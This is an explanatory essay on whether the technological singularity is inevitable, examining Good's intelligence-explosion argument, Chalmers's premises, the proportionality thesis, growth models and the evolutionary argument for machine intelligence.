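# Is the technological singularity inevitable, and how does its timing depend on the route to machine intelligence?

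## What is the technological singularity, and what would make it inevitable?

The technological singularity is a hypothetical rapid rise of machine intelligence far beyond the human level, driven by machines helping to build better machines. In 1951 the mathematician Alan Turing thought it probable that machine thinking "would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers" (quoted in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, Muehlhauser's 2012 timeline of early writing on the subject). The word "singularity" entered the discussion separately in 1958, when the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about technical progress so fast that human affairs could not go on as before. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge took up the word in a 1983 article, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil spread it with a popular book in 2005, as the philosopher David Chalmers recounts in *The Singularity*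 (2010).

Whether the singularity is inevitable is a separate question from when it might happen. The timing depends partly on whether people reach machine intelligence by evolving it on computers, copying it from a brain, or designing and training it.

### Good's argument

The statistician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism for the singularity in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. If people designed the first such machine, it could therefore design one better than itself, and the same reasoning applies to each successor. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine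 is the last invention people need ever make.

He thought an ultraintelligent machine would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion, but he considered it only "more probable than not" that anyone would build one within the twentieth century, in a passage that Vinge quotes in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). His certainty about the explosion was conditional on the machine being built, and a good deal of later writing about inevitability overlooks that condition.

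Researchers today use Good's term "intelligence explosion" in much the same way. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) defines it as AI systems designing and building more capable AI systems in a loop that makes AI progress very fast, but sets no threshold for "very fast". *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses a description in which years of advances happen within months. Recursive self-improvement is a related but broader term. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) applies it whenever AI contributes to making better AI, even if people still do almost all the work or the gains soon fizzle out, so recursive self-improvement can happen without an intelligence explosion.

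### What people mean by "singularity"

Chalmers distinguishes three senses of "singularity". In the loose sense, it means ever faster technological change with unpredictable consequences. In a very strict sense, it means a point at which speed and intelligence go to infinity. In what he considers the core sense, it means the intelligence explosion that Good described, whether or not anything goes to infinity. From here on, "technological singularity" refers only to this core sense.

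The loose sense of "singularity" is still common. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) includes two examples, one of them from Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who wrote in June 2025 that "we are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started". A claim like Altman's is hard to test because it doesn't specify a quantity or rate. Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity* lists nine meanings from the literature and notes that few people, if any, find the strict sense, infinite progress, plausible.

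Mixing these senses causes serious confusion, because evidence for one can be evidence against another. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, made this point in a post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007). A forecaster who extends today's curve of computer hardware to 2099 assumes that the curve will keep its shape after minds smarter than ours take over the design work, but an intelligence explosion would bend it sharply upwards. Anyone who believes that the future beyond such minds is strictly unpredictable has no basis for extending the curve that far.

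### Faster is not the same as smarter

A second idea, which Chalmers calls a speed explosion, often accompanies the intelligence explosion. In 1985 the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff imagined machines of human ability working to improve computers. If computing speed doubles with every two years of their work, the machines run twice as fast after the first two years, so they need only one more calendar year for the next doubling, then six months, then three. The intervals add up to four years, by which time speed in this model has doubled infinitely many times.

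A speed explosion gives the same minds more thinking time per day, while an intelligence explosion produces better minds. Either could happen without the other. Vinge doubted that a dog's mind run at very high speed would reach any human insight, even after the equivalent of a thousand years of life. Speed still affects timing. If each generation of machines is both somewhat smarter and twice as fast, improvements arrive at ever shorter intervals.

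### Linear, exponential and hyperbolic growth

Solomonoff's halving intervals are an example of hyperbolic growth, which people easily confuse with exponential growth. Ord shows how one equation covers the main cases. Let A be some measure of capability and let its rate of growth be

dA/dt = kAᵖ

where k is a constant and p says how strongly present capability feeds into further improvement. If p is 0, the same amount arrives every year and growth is linear. If p is 1, the same percentage arrives every year and growth is exponential. If p is above 1, the percentage itself rises as A rises, and the curve goes to infinity at a finite date. Here is one curve of each kind, all starting from 1:

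| Year (t) | Linear: 1 + t | Exponential: 2ᵗ | Hyperbolic: 10/(10 − t) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 6 | 32 | 2 |
| 9 | 10 | 512 | 10 |
| 9.9 | 10.9 | 955 | 100 |
| 9.999 | 11.0 | 1,023 | 10,000 |
| 10 | 11 | 1,024 | no finite value |

The hyperbola takes five years to double, then two and a half, then one and a quarter. With these constants, it stays below the exponential curve until about four days before it becomes infinite. An observer in year 5 would have no reason to expect the hyperbola to overtake the exponential.

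Growth is called singular when the model describing it reaches infinity at a finite date. The best-known example is a model of human population. Li and colleagues recount that in 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two co-authors fitted a hyperbola to two thousand years of world population, and the curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. By the 1970s, population growth had stopped following the curve. Modellers of AI progress do not expect infinite growth either. In Ord's view, a hyperbola may describe a process well for a limited period, but something missing from the model must take over before the date at which the curve reaches infinity.

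He also gives a reason to expect less than singular growth. Improvement comes in rounds, and he calls the time each round takes the generation time. If that time cannot fall below some minimum, only finitely many rounds fit into any finite period. Each round adds a finite amount, so the total stays finite however large the improvements become, although growth can still be faster than any exponential.

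The case for a singularity depends on how intelligence is measured. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, Walsh (2016) points out that exponential growth in intelligence becomes linear on a logarithmic scale, and no agreed unit of intelligence settles which scale is right. Kurzweil (2001) faces the same problem in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*. He describes the singularity as the nearly vertical phase of exponential growth, while granting that growth stays finite. But an exponential curve has no such phase, because where it seems to turn upwards depends on how the axes are drawn.

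Computation is easier to count. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one basic arithmetic step, such as adding or multiplying two numbers with decimal places. FLOPS, with a capital S, is the number of those operations per second. A computer that runs at 10¹⁵ FLOPS for a day performs about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. FLOP is used for totals, such as the computation needed to train a model or rerun evolution, while FLOPS is used for rates, such as the speed a simulated brain would need to keep pace with a living one. Neither measures intelligence, since a better program can do more with the same number of operations.

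### The routes, and why the choice could matter twice

Human-level AI means a machine at least as capable as an average human across intellectual tasks. Chalmers and Vinge between them describe several ways of getting there, or of getting past it:

- Artificial evolution: a computer varies a population of candidate programs, keeps those that score best on some test, and repeats the cycle.
- Brain emulation: researchers simulate a particular brain on a computer, closely enough to reproduce its behaviour.
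- Hand-written programs: people write the program for an intelligent machine themselves, perhaps with a database of knowledge about the world.
- Machine learning: people build an initial system and a learning procedure, and the system acquires its abilities from data or experience.
- Enhancement of human brains: drugs, genetic changes, surgery or implants make people more intelligent than anyone is now.

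Opinions about the most likely route have varied. Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", which is similar to the neural networks developers train today. Vinge suspected in 1993 that linking people more closely with computers would be easier than building a mind from nothing, because the hardest development problems are already solved in humans. Chalmers doubted only that hand-written programs would succeed.

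The date of human-level AI depends on the route because each route has different requirements. Artificial evolution needs a great deal of computation. Brain emulation needs both computation and detailed knowledge of the brain. Programming a mind by hand needs an understanding of thought that nobody has. Chalmers noted that some forecasters at the time extrapolated from computer hardware and others from progress in brain emulation, while he believed the bottleneck was finding the right algorithms. Forecasters who agree about hardware can therefore still disagree by decades about when human-level AI will arrive.

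The route to human-level machine intelligence could also affect how fast intelligence rises beyond that level. Chalmers calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Machine learning and artificial evolution look extendible, because improving the procedure and running it for longer should produce a better system. Emulation does not seem extendible by itself, because copying a brain more accurately does not make it more intelligent. Emulated researchers might run on faster hardware or in large groups, and so find an extendible method sooner than we would, but further gains would then come from that method. Enhanced brains would keep the speed limits of biology for as long as they had a biological core.

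Each round of improvement also takes longer on some routes than on others. Davidson and colleagues put the main delay in improving AI software at about three months, the time it takes to train a new leading model. Better chip designs take many months to reach factories and be produced in quantity, and new chip factories take years to build. The rise could be sudden if software alone can sustain the feedback, but not if each round needs new factories or a generation of genetically altered children who must first grow up. The route that reaches human level first is therefore not necessarily the fastest from there on.

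### Three grounds for calling it inevitable

People who say the singularity is inevitable give different reasons. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) find three mechanisms in Vinge's 1993 paper: constant acceleration of technology, an intelligence explosion, and the human desire for competitive advantage. Each supports a separate claim of inevitability, and different evidence would refute each claim.

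The claim closest to Good's is that the logic of self-design guarantees a singularity, because once machines can design machines, improvement feeds on itself. A finding that this feedback weakens would refute the claim. Walsh, a computer scientist who expected superhuman machines but no runaway improvement, gives a simple example in which the first redesign adds half of the system's original intelligence, the next a quarter, and the next an eighth. The system improves forever but never reaches double its starting level. Walsh also argues that being good at a task is different from being good at getting better at it, so a machine could excel at mathematics or language without being able to improve the learning procedure that made it. A hard ceiling on intelligence not far above our own would also refute the claim. Evidence against it would be a series of AI systems that do more and more of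 the research while each new generation gains less than the last.

Even if no such finding turns up, the argument from self-design supports only a conditional conclusion. Chalmers, whose formal version of the argument is more careful than Good's, qualifies his conclusion with the words "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create intelligent systems, such as a disaster, unwillingness, or active prevention.

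Kurzweil instead bases the case for inevitability on history. In his account, the rate of progress doubles every decade and has been speeding up since long before there were computers, so the twenty-first century should see roughly 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. If the first decade counts as 20 years of progress and the next as 40, the tenth counts as 10,240 and the total is 20,460. A general slowdown would refute this claim, but a slowdown in one technology would not, because Kurzweil expects each technology to exhaust itself and another to take its place. This makes the claim hard to refute, since a defender can always say that a few more years are needed. Fisher and Severini cite an estimate by economists that research productivity halves roughly every 13 years, which is contrary evidence that does not depend on any single technology.

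Vinge based his 1993 argument for inevitability on competition. "But if the technological Singularity can happen, it will", he wrote, because every advance in automation brings an advantage that some rival will want. A counterexample would be a ban or slowdown that competitors kept to for a long time although each stood to gain by breaking it. The argument also depends on the singularity being possible, since competition gives people a reason to build it but does not make it possible. Vinge allowed that the singularity might never come, and said that in that case we would see hardware stop improving in the early 2000s, because people could not automate the design work that further progress required.

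The three grounds for inevitability complement one another. Self-design depends on a first capable machine, acceleration is supposed to deliver that machine, and competition is supposed to ensure that somebody wants it. A claim that the singularity is inevitable therefore requires all three to hold. Vinge thought that having several routes helped, since a failure on one would leave the others open, but he also wrote that most of his routes depended largely on better computer hardware, so a stall in hardware would have hurt them together. Fisher and Severini call those who believe the change is inevitable strong transformationalists, and those who think it merely likely weak ones. A weak transformationalist can respond to the failure of one ground by lowering an estimate of likelihood, but a strong one has to show that none of them can fail.

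## Does the argument from self-improving machines go through?

Good's argument for an intelligence explosion takes only a few sentences, and it leaves open how much better each machine would be than the last. In 2010 Chalmers rebuilt it from numbered premises, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which step fails:

1. There will be human-level AI (before long, absent defeaters).
2. Once human-level AI exists, AI more intelligent than any human will follow (soon after, absent defeaters).
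3. Once AI more intelligent than any human exists, superintelligence will follow (soon after, absent defeaters).

If the premises are true and there are no defeaters, superintelligence will come before too long. In the premises, "before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. Chalmers chose these bounds to be cautious, when many advocates expected the whole sequence up to superintelligence within decades. He would have been surprised to see human-level AI before 2040, but he put the chance of it before 2100 above one half. The wide bounds make the premises easier to defend, but they also make the argument of little use for predicting when superintelligence will arrive.

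The qualification "absent defeaters" covers only obstacles such as a war or a ban. A discovery that machines beyond human level are impossible, or that each generation improves less than the last, would instead make a premise false.

Chalmers gives two arguments for the first premise. The first is that the brain is a machine, people will learn to simulate it closely, and a close simulation would behave as intelligently as the original. The second is that evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. Chalmers measures intelligence by behaviour alone, which lets him set aside the philosopher John Searle's objection that a simulated brain might understand nothing. A machine that behaves like a superintelligence would change the world either way. In his 2012 reply to commentators, Chalmers relied mainly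 on the brain argument because the evolutionary argument faced an objection. Intelligence may have evolved by extraordinary luck, and our existence can't rule that out, because any beings able to ask the question would have had that luck.

A system far below people in most respects might be able to start the process if it were good enough at designing better systems. Chalmers noted this possibility but thought humans were the clearest case of a starting point.

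### From human level to beyond it

The second premise depends on the claim that human-level AI will come from an extendible method, which is one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems, or from a method that soon leads to an extendible one. Given that claim, the rest follows from the definition of "extendible".

Machine learning and artificial evolution appear to qualify, but brain emulation by itself does not. Ordinary reproduction is still the standard way to create a human-level intelligence, but it does not qualify either, because it cannot be improved to produce more intelligent children, except perhaps through genetic engineering.

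If emulation reaches human level first, the second premise therefore has to allow time for somebody to find an extendible method. Chalmers expects the emulations to shorten that search, partly because researchers could alter them or study them to learn how thinking works. His bound of decades looks reasonable whether machine learning or emulation comes first, but a bound of years is much harder to justify for emulation.

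The AI researcher Igor Aleksander objected that designing a system beyond human level would require complete self-knowledge and a complete theory of the mind. As Chalmers replied, neither learning nor evolution requires the designer to understand the result, and researchers could copy a brain by brute force and work out the theory afterwards. The objection is serious only for hand-written programs, which Chalmers already thought unlikely to succeed.

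McDermott (2012), in *Theorem (informal statement)*, made the more technical objection that there are no extendible methods in Chalmers's sense unless P = NP. P = NP means that whenever a computer can check a solution quickly, it can also find one quickly, which most computer scientists think is false. But such results concern how fast the work grows as problems become larger without limit, while the second premise requires only a small step past the human level. Chalmers made the same reply to McDermott's broader complaint that no method is extendible forever. Later steps can use other methods, which the more intelligent systems would find for themselves.

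That leaves the possibility that humans happen to be at a limit. Perhaps nothing can be much more intelligent than we are, or we can't create anything more intelligent than ourselves. Both are possible, but either would be a remarkable coincidence.

### The proportionality thesis

The third premise is Good's argument in the form of a mathematical induction, which establishes a first case and then shows that each case brings about the next. AI₁, the first machine beyond human level, is more intelligent than its creator, AI₀, by some amount δ. It should therefore be able to create a machine, AI₂, that is at least δ more intelligent than anything AI₀ could create. AI₂ creates AI₃ in the same way, and enough steps of size δ add up to superintelligence.

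Most of the argument is true by definition. Its substantive claim, which Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, is that a more intelligent designer can make correspondingly more intelligent machines. Good's reasoning supports only the weaker claim that a better designer can make a better machine.

Chalmers illustrates how the thesis could fail with a 10 percent increase in intelligence that leads to a 5 percent increase in the next generation, then 2.5 percent, and so on. The total after any number of generations is

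1.10 × 1.05 × 1.025 × 1.0125 × … ≈ 1.21

so the machines never become more than about 21 percent more intelligent than the starting point. The table compares this case with others in which the gains fade more slowly or not at all. Each entry is a multiple of the starting intelligence.

| Generations | Every gain is 10% | Each gain is 98% of the last | Each gain is 90% of the last | Each gain is 50% of the last |
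| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 5 | 1.61 | 1.58 | 1.48 | 1.21 |
| 10 | 2.59 | 2.40 | 1.88 | 1.21 |
| 50 | 117 | 22 | 2.64 | 1.21 |
| Unlimited | no ceiling | 131 | 2.65 | 1.21 |

Suppose superintelligence means a hundred times human intelligence, the figure Chalmers uses as an example. Machines could reach that level even if the thesis did not hold exactly, but only if their gains shrank very slowly. Gains that were each 98 percent as large as the last would get them there after 144 generations, but at 90 percent, their intelligence would level off at less than three times the starting point.

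If the gains don't fade, a hundredfold increase takes 49 generations. At two years each, that is 98 years, too long for "within decades". At three months each, the time Davidson and colleagues give for training a new leading model, it is about 12 years. Chalmers gets his short timescale from hardware, since he expects machines beyond human level to run much faster than brains. If each generation were also twice as fast as the last, the whole series would fit into Solomonoff's four years. But 49 doublings multiply speed by more than 500 trillion, and he accepts that physics would eventually end such a process.

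Chalmers points out that the thesis need only hold for one type of system that we can build, for one size of step, and for perhaps a hundred generations. This answers the complaint that nothing grows forever. McDermott also objected that a series of ever smaller increases reaches a limit, as in Walsh's example of a system that never doubles its intelligence. The induction formally excludes such a series because every step must be at least δ. But it only stipulates this minimum, and the dispute is over whether real machines could keep taking steps of that size.

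A teacher in an audience at Berkeley once gave Chalmers a parody of Good's argument. A superteacher is someone we have taught to surpass every existing teacher. Training teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Nobody expects this to happen. We may not know how to train a superteacher, and a teacher who is 10 percent better probably does not produce pupils who teach 10 percent better, partly because a human brain can absorb only so much. The parody has the same form as Good's argument, so the form alone cannot establish the conclusion. For Good's argument to work, designing AI must differ from teaching in some relevant way.

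### What would be growing

This argument assumes that intelligence is a single quantity that we can compare between humans and machines. Chalmers also gives a version that avoids this assumption. Let G be a specific ability, such as programming, and let G′ be the highest level of G that a given designer can build into a system. G is self-amplifying if we can build a system with more G than we have, and if a designer with 10 percent more G also has at least 10 percent more G′. Then if people score 100 on G and can build a system that scores 110, that system can build one that scores 121, and so on.

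An explosion in programming ability might not matter much by itself. So the argument also requires a second ability, H, that people care about, such as scientific reasoning, and a high enough G must make any level of H achievable. H need not rise in proportion to G. If multiplying H by a hundred takes a thousandfold increase in G, and G grows 10 percent per generation, the process takes 73 generations instead of 49. The link can also be indirect, since a brilliant designer could design happy systems without being happy.

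This version helps against critics who deny that general intelligence exists, but it leaves Walsh's problem of scale unsolved. Suppose people score 100 and superintelligence begins at 10,000. On a base-10 logarithmic scale, these scores become 2 and 4. Each 10 percent gain on the original scale adds about 0.04 on the logarithmic scale, which is a gain of about 2 percent at the human level but only 1 percent where superintelligence begins. The proportionality thesis therefore holds for these machines on the original scale but fails for the same machines on the logarithmic one.

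Ord finds this ambiguity in ordinary measures of AI progress. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly on the Elo scale, the usual rating system for players. But Elo is a logarithm of playing strength, so it is also correct to say that the programs' odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially.

A change of scale can even create an infinity. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, imagines a chess program whose skill I rises steadily towards perfect play, which counts as 1. If we measure the program by 1/(1 − I), a skill of 0.9 becomes 10, 0.99 becomes 100, and perfect play becomes infinite. Ord calls this a coordinate singularity, a term from physics for an infinity that comes from the choice of measure. He also shows that taking logarithms does not change whether growth reaches infinity at a finite date. This result is reassuring for people who model infinite growth,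 but the technological singularity requires only a very large rise, and whether such a rise counts as accelerating can still depend on the scale.

Chalmers responds by allowing only measures that fit our intuitive sense of intelligence. This works for the conclusion, because a gap as wide as that between a human and a mouse is large on any sensible scale. It works less well for the proportionality thesis, since we cannot tell by intuition whether one machine is 10 percent or 5 percent more intelligent than another.

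Hutter asks whether intelligence could explode at all. He defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. A formal version of this definition gives every agent a score between 0 and 1, so intelligence has an upper limit on this measure. The highest score belongs to AIXI, an idealised agent that no computer can run. If the world consisted only of noughts and crosses, players would quickly reach the limit, and faster computers could not make anyone play better. Hutter doubts that humans are near the limit in the real world but says he cannot rule it out. A limit on the score would not settle whether intelligence could explode, since even a tiny lead, as in a sprint, can decide who wins everything.

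Hutter also distinguishes intelligence from speed. If a society of simulated people and their whole world ran faster and faster, the people would notice only that the outside world seemed to slow down. Outsiders could follow events for a while by replaying recordings in slow motion, but would soon lose track and perhaps see only what looked like noise. He concludes that an explosion might take place without anyone experiencing it as one. In his 2012 reply, Chalmers thought this unlikely, because some processes would not speed up and the inhabitants could compare themselves with those. An explosion that used more and more of the world's matter for computers would also be hard for outsiders to miss.

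Hutter's examples show that extra computing power does not automatically count as extra intelligence. He thought a simulated society with fixed computing power would probably not undergo an intelligence explosion, even if it improved its algorithms. He offered no calculation for this, and his view conflicts with the more recent idea that software alone could sustain the feedback.

### Obstacles and replies

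Chalmers divides the obstacles to a singularity into structural, correlation and manifestation obstacles. Structural obstacles prevent self-amplification: intelligence may have a ceiling near the human level, people may be unable to build anything better than themselves, or returns may diminish. A correlation obstacle would arise if some narrow ability exploded without improving anything people care about. Manifestation obstacles are the defeaters, which for Chalmers also include shortages of energy or money. He considers defeaters the most serious kind of obstacle. He thinks the most likely defeater is a lack of will, and Hutter agrees. Whether people could hold back is a separate, practical question.

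Chalmers takes diminishing returns most seriously of the structural obstacles. Gradual improvement could get stuck at a design that no small change improves, but designers can also spot a promising design quite different from the current one and move straight to it. Even if the algorithms do reach a limit, he argues, machines could still become faster and more numerous without becoming more intelligent. A being that did in one second what took hundreds of gifted scientists five years on the Manhattan Project would be far beyond us in practice.

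People disagree about how much it helps to add more researchers. The discussion of *rebooting the singularity*, a post about a paper that Tom Davidson co-wrote in reply to recent sceptics, includes a thought experiment about copying a talented researcher called Ava. The post's author argues that the copies could retrain and develop their own ideas, whereas a firm that keeps hiring ordinary researchers has to accept less and less able ones. A commenter replies that a company full of Avas would share all her blind spots. Both could be right, since much depends on how different the copies become once they start working.

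In 2012 the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* published 26 commentaries on the 2010 paper. By Chalmers's rough count, four fully endorsed a singularity, eleven were sympathetic, three were mildly sceptical and seven rejected it. The journal had invited many of the contributors, so the count does not measure expert opinion. Several commentaries attacked the first premise, arguing that machines would lack embodiment, culture or understanding. Chalmers answered that designers could include anything that intelligence turned out to require.

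The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord used the theory of computation to argue that AI could never rise to superintelligence, because an ordinary computer cannot create a machine of a more powerful computational class. But mice, apes and Einstein may all belong to the same class, and nothing in the theory implies that humans are near the upper limit of intelligence within it.

The economist Robin Hanson found the conclusion too weak to be interesting, because human intelligence is growing anyway. Average IQ scores have risen by about three points per decade. Chalmers replied that three centuries at that rate would add 90 points, far less than the gap between a mouse and a human.

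In the guest editor's *Introduction*, Awret (2012) presents a less direct argument, by the philosopher Jesse Prinz, as a dilemma: either we are already simulated minds and the singularity has happened, or we are not and it never will. Prinz started from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that simulated people may far outnumber others. If singularities are likely, he argued, we are probably simulations run by superintelligent beings, who would destroy us before we could threaten them. Chalmers doubted that they would destroy us, since they might run millions of simulations at once and look only at the statistics, with little to fear from any of them. Even if Prinz is right, destruction by our creators counts as a defeater, and the argument for a singularity already makes an exception for those.

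One contributor, the physicist Frank Tipler, claimed that a singularity is strictly inevitable. He argued that the laws of physics require the universe to collapse in a particular way that only artificial intelligence could bring about. Chalmers deferred to physicists on the physics but pointed out that, by Tipler's reasoning, an AI at or below human level might be enough to cause this collapse.

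Chalmers expressed "a mild disappointment" that none of the commentators had focused on the proportionality thesis, because he thought the success of his argument might depend largely on it. This was slightly unfair to Aleksander, who, according to Awret, did suggest that increases in intelligence may bring diminishing returns in the ability to design.

### Is the thesis supported or assumed?

*Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad 2024) examines the proportionality thesis, which the commentators neglected. Chalmers had defended it in a few sentences. He suggested that a 10 percent increase in intelligence would probably lead to breakthroughs that raise the next generation's intelligence by more than 10 percent. Even among humans, he argued, a fairly small difference in ability, such as the one between Turing and an average person, can determine whether someone designs a computer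 or nothing of importance.

Thorstad replies that the first of these claims only restates the thesis, so the argument rests entirely on the comparison with Turing. That comparison is a single observation from the earliest days of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. Sceptics would also expect fast progress then, and it is no evidence about the fortieth generation of machines. The comparison also confuses intelligence with skill in design. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer. If the thesis is instead about design skill, the gap between Turing and an average person was not small, and it isn't clear that his machines had any design skill at all.

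These criticisms are correct, and they leave the proportionality thesis with almost no support from the 2010 paper, but they do not show that it is false. To argue that it is, Thorstad gives five general reasons to expect slower growth, including that good ideas become harder to find, and these need evidence of their own. He also attacks a strong hypothesis, which requires exponential or faster growth to continue until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Chalmers's induction could reach superintelligence even if the gains shrank a little over time.

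Thorstad mentions scaling laws as further evidence. These formulas, fitted to experiments, predict how much a model's errors fall as developers add computation, data or parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The predicted returns are typically too weak to satisfy the proportionality thesis. This is a useful warning that a machine learning method can be extendible and still yield less and less for each unit of input. But scaling laws bear on the thesis only indirectly, because they describe what happens when developers put more into much the same method, while the thesis is about designers who find better methods.

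Defenders have responded partly by claiming less. *Rebooting the singularity* distinguishes a weak and a strong version of the hypothesis, and argues that the weak one has much better support and is nearly as worrying for AI safety. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* also considers the most extreme scenarios highly improbable, but finds it credible that recursive self-improvement could quickly change AI abilities in ways that matter for safety. Both positions are easier to defend than Chalmers's conclusion, and neither claims a rise in intelligence as great as the one from mouse to human.

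Chalmers's argument is valid. Its first two premises are plausible, at least if machine learning or artificial evolution can reach the human level. The third is a conditional, and nobody has established its main condition by reasoning alone, so the argument does not show that a singularity is inevitable, even without defeaters. But a sceptic who accepts the first two premises still has to explain why the gains would fade soon enough to matter.

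Evidence about fading will be hard to interpret. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a research roadmap for recursive self-improvement, warns that even demonstrated gains in the ability to improve AI, over a limited number of generations, do not imply sustained acceleration. In the table above, machines reach 1.61 times the starting level after five generations if their gains never fade, and 1.58 times if each gain is 98 percent as large as the last. Researchers could easily miss that difference, although the first process has no ceiling and the second never exceeds 131 times the starting level. The roadmap recommends studying gains across generations together with the time and resources each generation takes, and whether progress in AI research carries over to other fields. For the proportionality thesis, the most useful measurement would be how much each generation of AI adds to the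 design of the next when computing power and human help stay the same.

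## Does natural evolution show that machine intelligence can be built?

The evolutionary argument for human-level AI is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it too. This argument is decades older than Chalmers's version of it.

The roboticist Hans Moravec (1978), in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, compared building machine intelligence to achieving flight. Birds, bats and insects showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before anyone built an aeroplane. Inventors lacked an engine with enough power for its weight. Once they had one, even clumsy designs flew, builders learned from flying them, and within a few decades aircraft had far surpassed birds. Moravec thought AI was similarly held back because the computers of the 1970s were at least a hundred thousand times too slow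 to match human vision.

Moravec also argued more generally that if something evolved, designing an equally good one cannot be impossibly difficult. Trying every combination of parts quickly becomes hopeless, since 20 parts with 10 options each allow 10²⁰ designs. Settling five parts at a time, in four stages, takes only 400,000 trials, although the result will probably be less efficient than the best possible design. Evolution is limited in the same way as engineers and also works in stages, building cells from proteins and animals from cells.

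*Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), an early reply to a related paper of his, doubted that a lack of processing power was the problem. It saw no guarantee that the AI ideas of the time would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power. A later essay, Center on Long-Term Risk's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, considers a different objection, that engineers might need a very long series of failed designs because evolution took billions of generations to produce birds. Engineers didn't need such a series to build aircraft, and according to the essay, the date when engines matched the power-to-weight ratio of bird muscle was a good guide to the date of the first flight.

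Chalmers suggested specifying that evolution produced human-level intelligence "mechanically and nonmiraculously". That makes it easier to accept that people can do the same, but anyone who thinks evolution needed extraordinary luck will then reject that premise.

### Two versions of the argument

The evolutionary argument can mean that intelligence is not a very hard problem, or that people could solve it by running evolution on computers. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, on the blog Rationally Speaking (2009), complained that a talk by Chalmers had blurred natural, artificial and simulated evolution together. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, separate the two versions, which start from the same premises:

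1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If evolution produced human intelligence, then doing so was not hard for evolution. (It did not, for instance, depend on luck that almost no planet has.)

The argument from problem difficulty adds that whatever was not hard for evolution is not extremely difficult for engineers, and that engineers will probably soon solve any problem that is not extremely difficult, though it doesn't specify how. The argument from evolutionary algorithms instead adds that computers will soon be fast enough to repeat the relevant part of evolution on a human timescale. That depends on how much computation is needed, and Shulman and Bostrom found that the amount is far out of reach unless it can be reduced enormously.

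Inferring from evolution that engineers can build machine intelligence requires some optimism about engineers, and Shulman and Bostrom point out that evidence for this optimism must come from elsewhere. Someone who was optimistic enough would not need the evolutionary argument, because clever engineers might also solve problems that were extremely hard for evolution.

Both versions fail if the second premise is false, and that premise is much harder to support than it looks.

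### Why our own existence tells us so little

Two hypothetical universes have the same vast number of living planets. In one, a smooth path of small improvements leads from the simplest nervous systems to human-level brains, and most living planets eventually produce human-level intelligence. In the other, workable designs are so rare that only 1 living planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ does. Could the inhabitants tell which universe they were in just from the fact that they had evolved?

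1. On planets where intelligence never evolved, there is nobody to ask the question.
2. Everyone who asks therefore lives on a planet where evolution succeeded.
3. This is true of every inquirer in both universes.
4. An observation that is certain on both hypotheses gives no reason to prefer either.

This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because only worlds that produce observers can be observed. The example assumes that the universe is far larger than the part we can see, large enough for intelligence to appear somewhere despite such low odds.

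The effect also weakens the comparison with flight. Our existence does not depend on birds, bats or insects being able to fly, so we could easily have found ourselves on a planet without flying animals. The fact that flight evolved several times is therefore good evidence that it is not very hard to evolve. Human-level intelligence has evolved only once that we know of, in our own lineage, and we would have found it there however hard it was to evolve.

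### Two ways of reasoning about observers

Philosophers disagree about how to correct for such effects, and Shulman and Bostrom examine the two leading approaches. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), people should reason as if they were randomly picked from all the observers in some group they belong to, such as all intelligent beings. Under the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), a person's own existence is also evidence for hypotheses on which there are more observers like them.

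Suppose God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people in numbered rooms if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails. You wake up in one of the rooms, and later learn that its number is between 1 and 10. With all the people created as the group, the two approaches give these probabilities for heads:

| | Before you learn the room number | After you learn it is 10 or below |
| --- | --- | --- |
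| SSA | 1/2 | 100/101 |
| SSA with SIA | 1/101 | 1/2 |

On SSA alone, existing is no evidence about how the coin landed. A low room number is evidence for heads, because everyone has a low number after heads and only 1 percent of people do after tails. SIA makes tails a hundred times as likely before the room number is known, because tails creates a hundred times as many people. Learning that the number is low then cancels this out.

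Under SSA, as in the four steps above, the fact that we evolved does not favour either universe. But SSA does let us learn from traits that observers don't need. If we thought it equally likely that echolocation appears on 1 percent of planets like ours or on all of them, finding bats on Earth would make the second hypothesis a hundred times as likely as the first.

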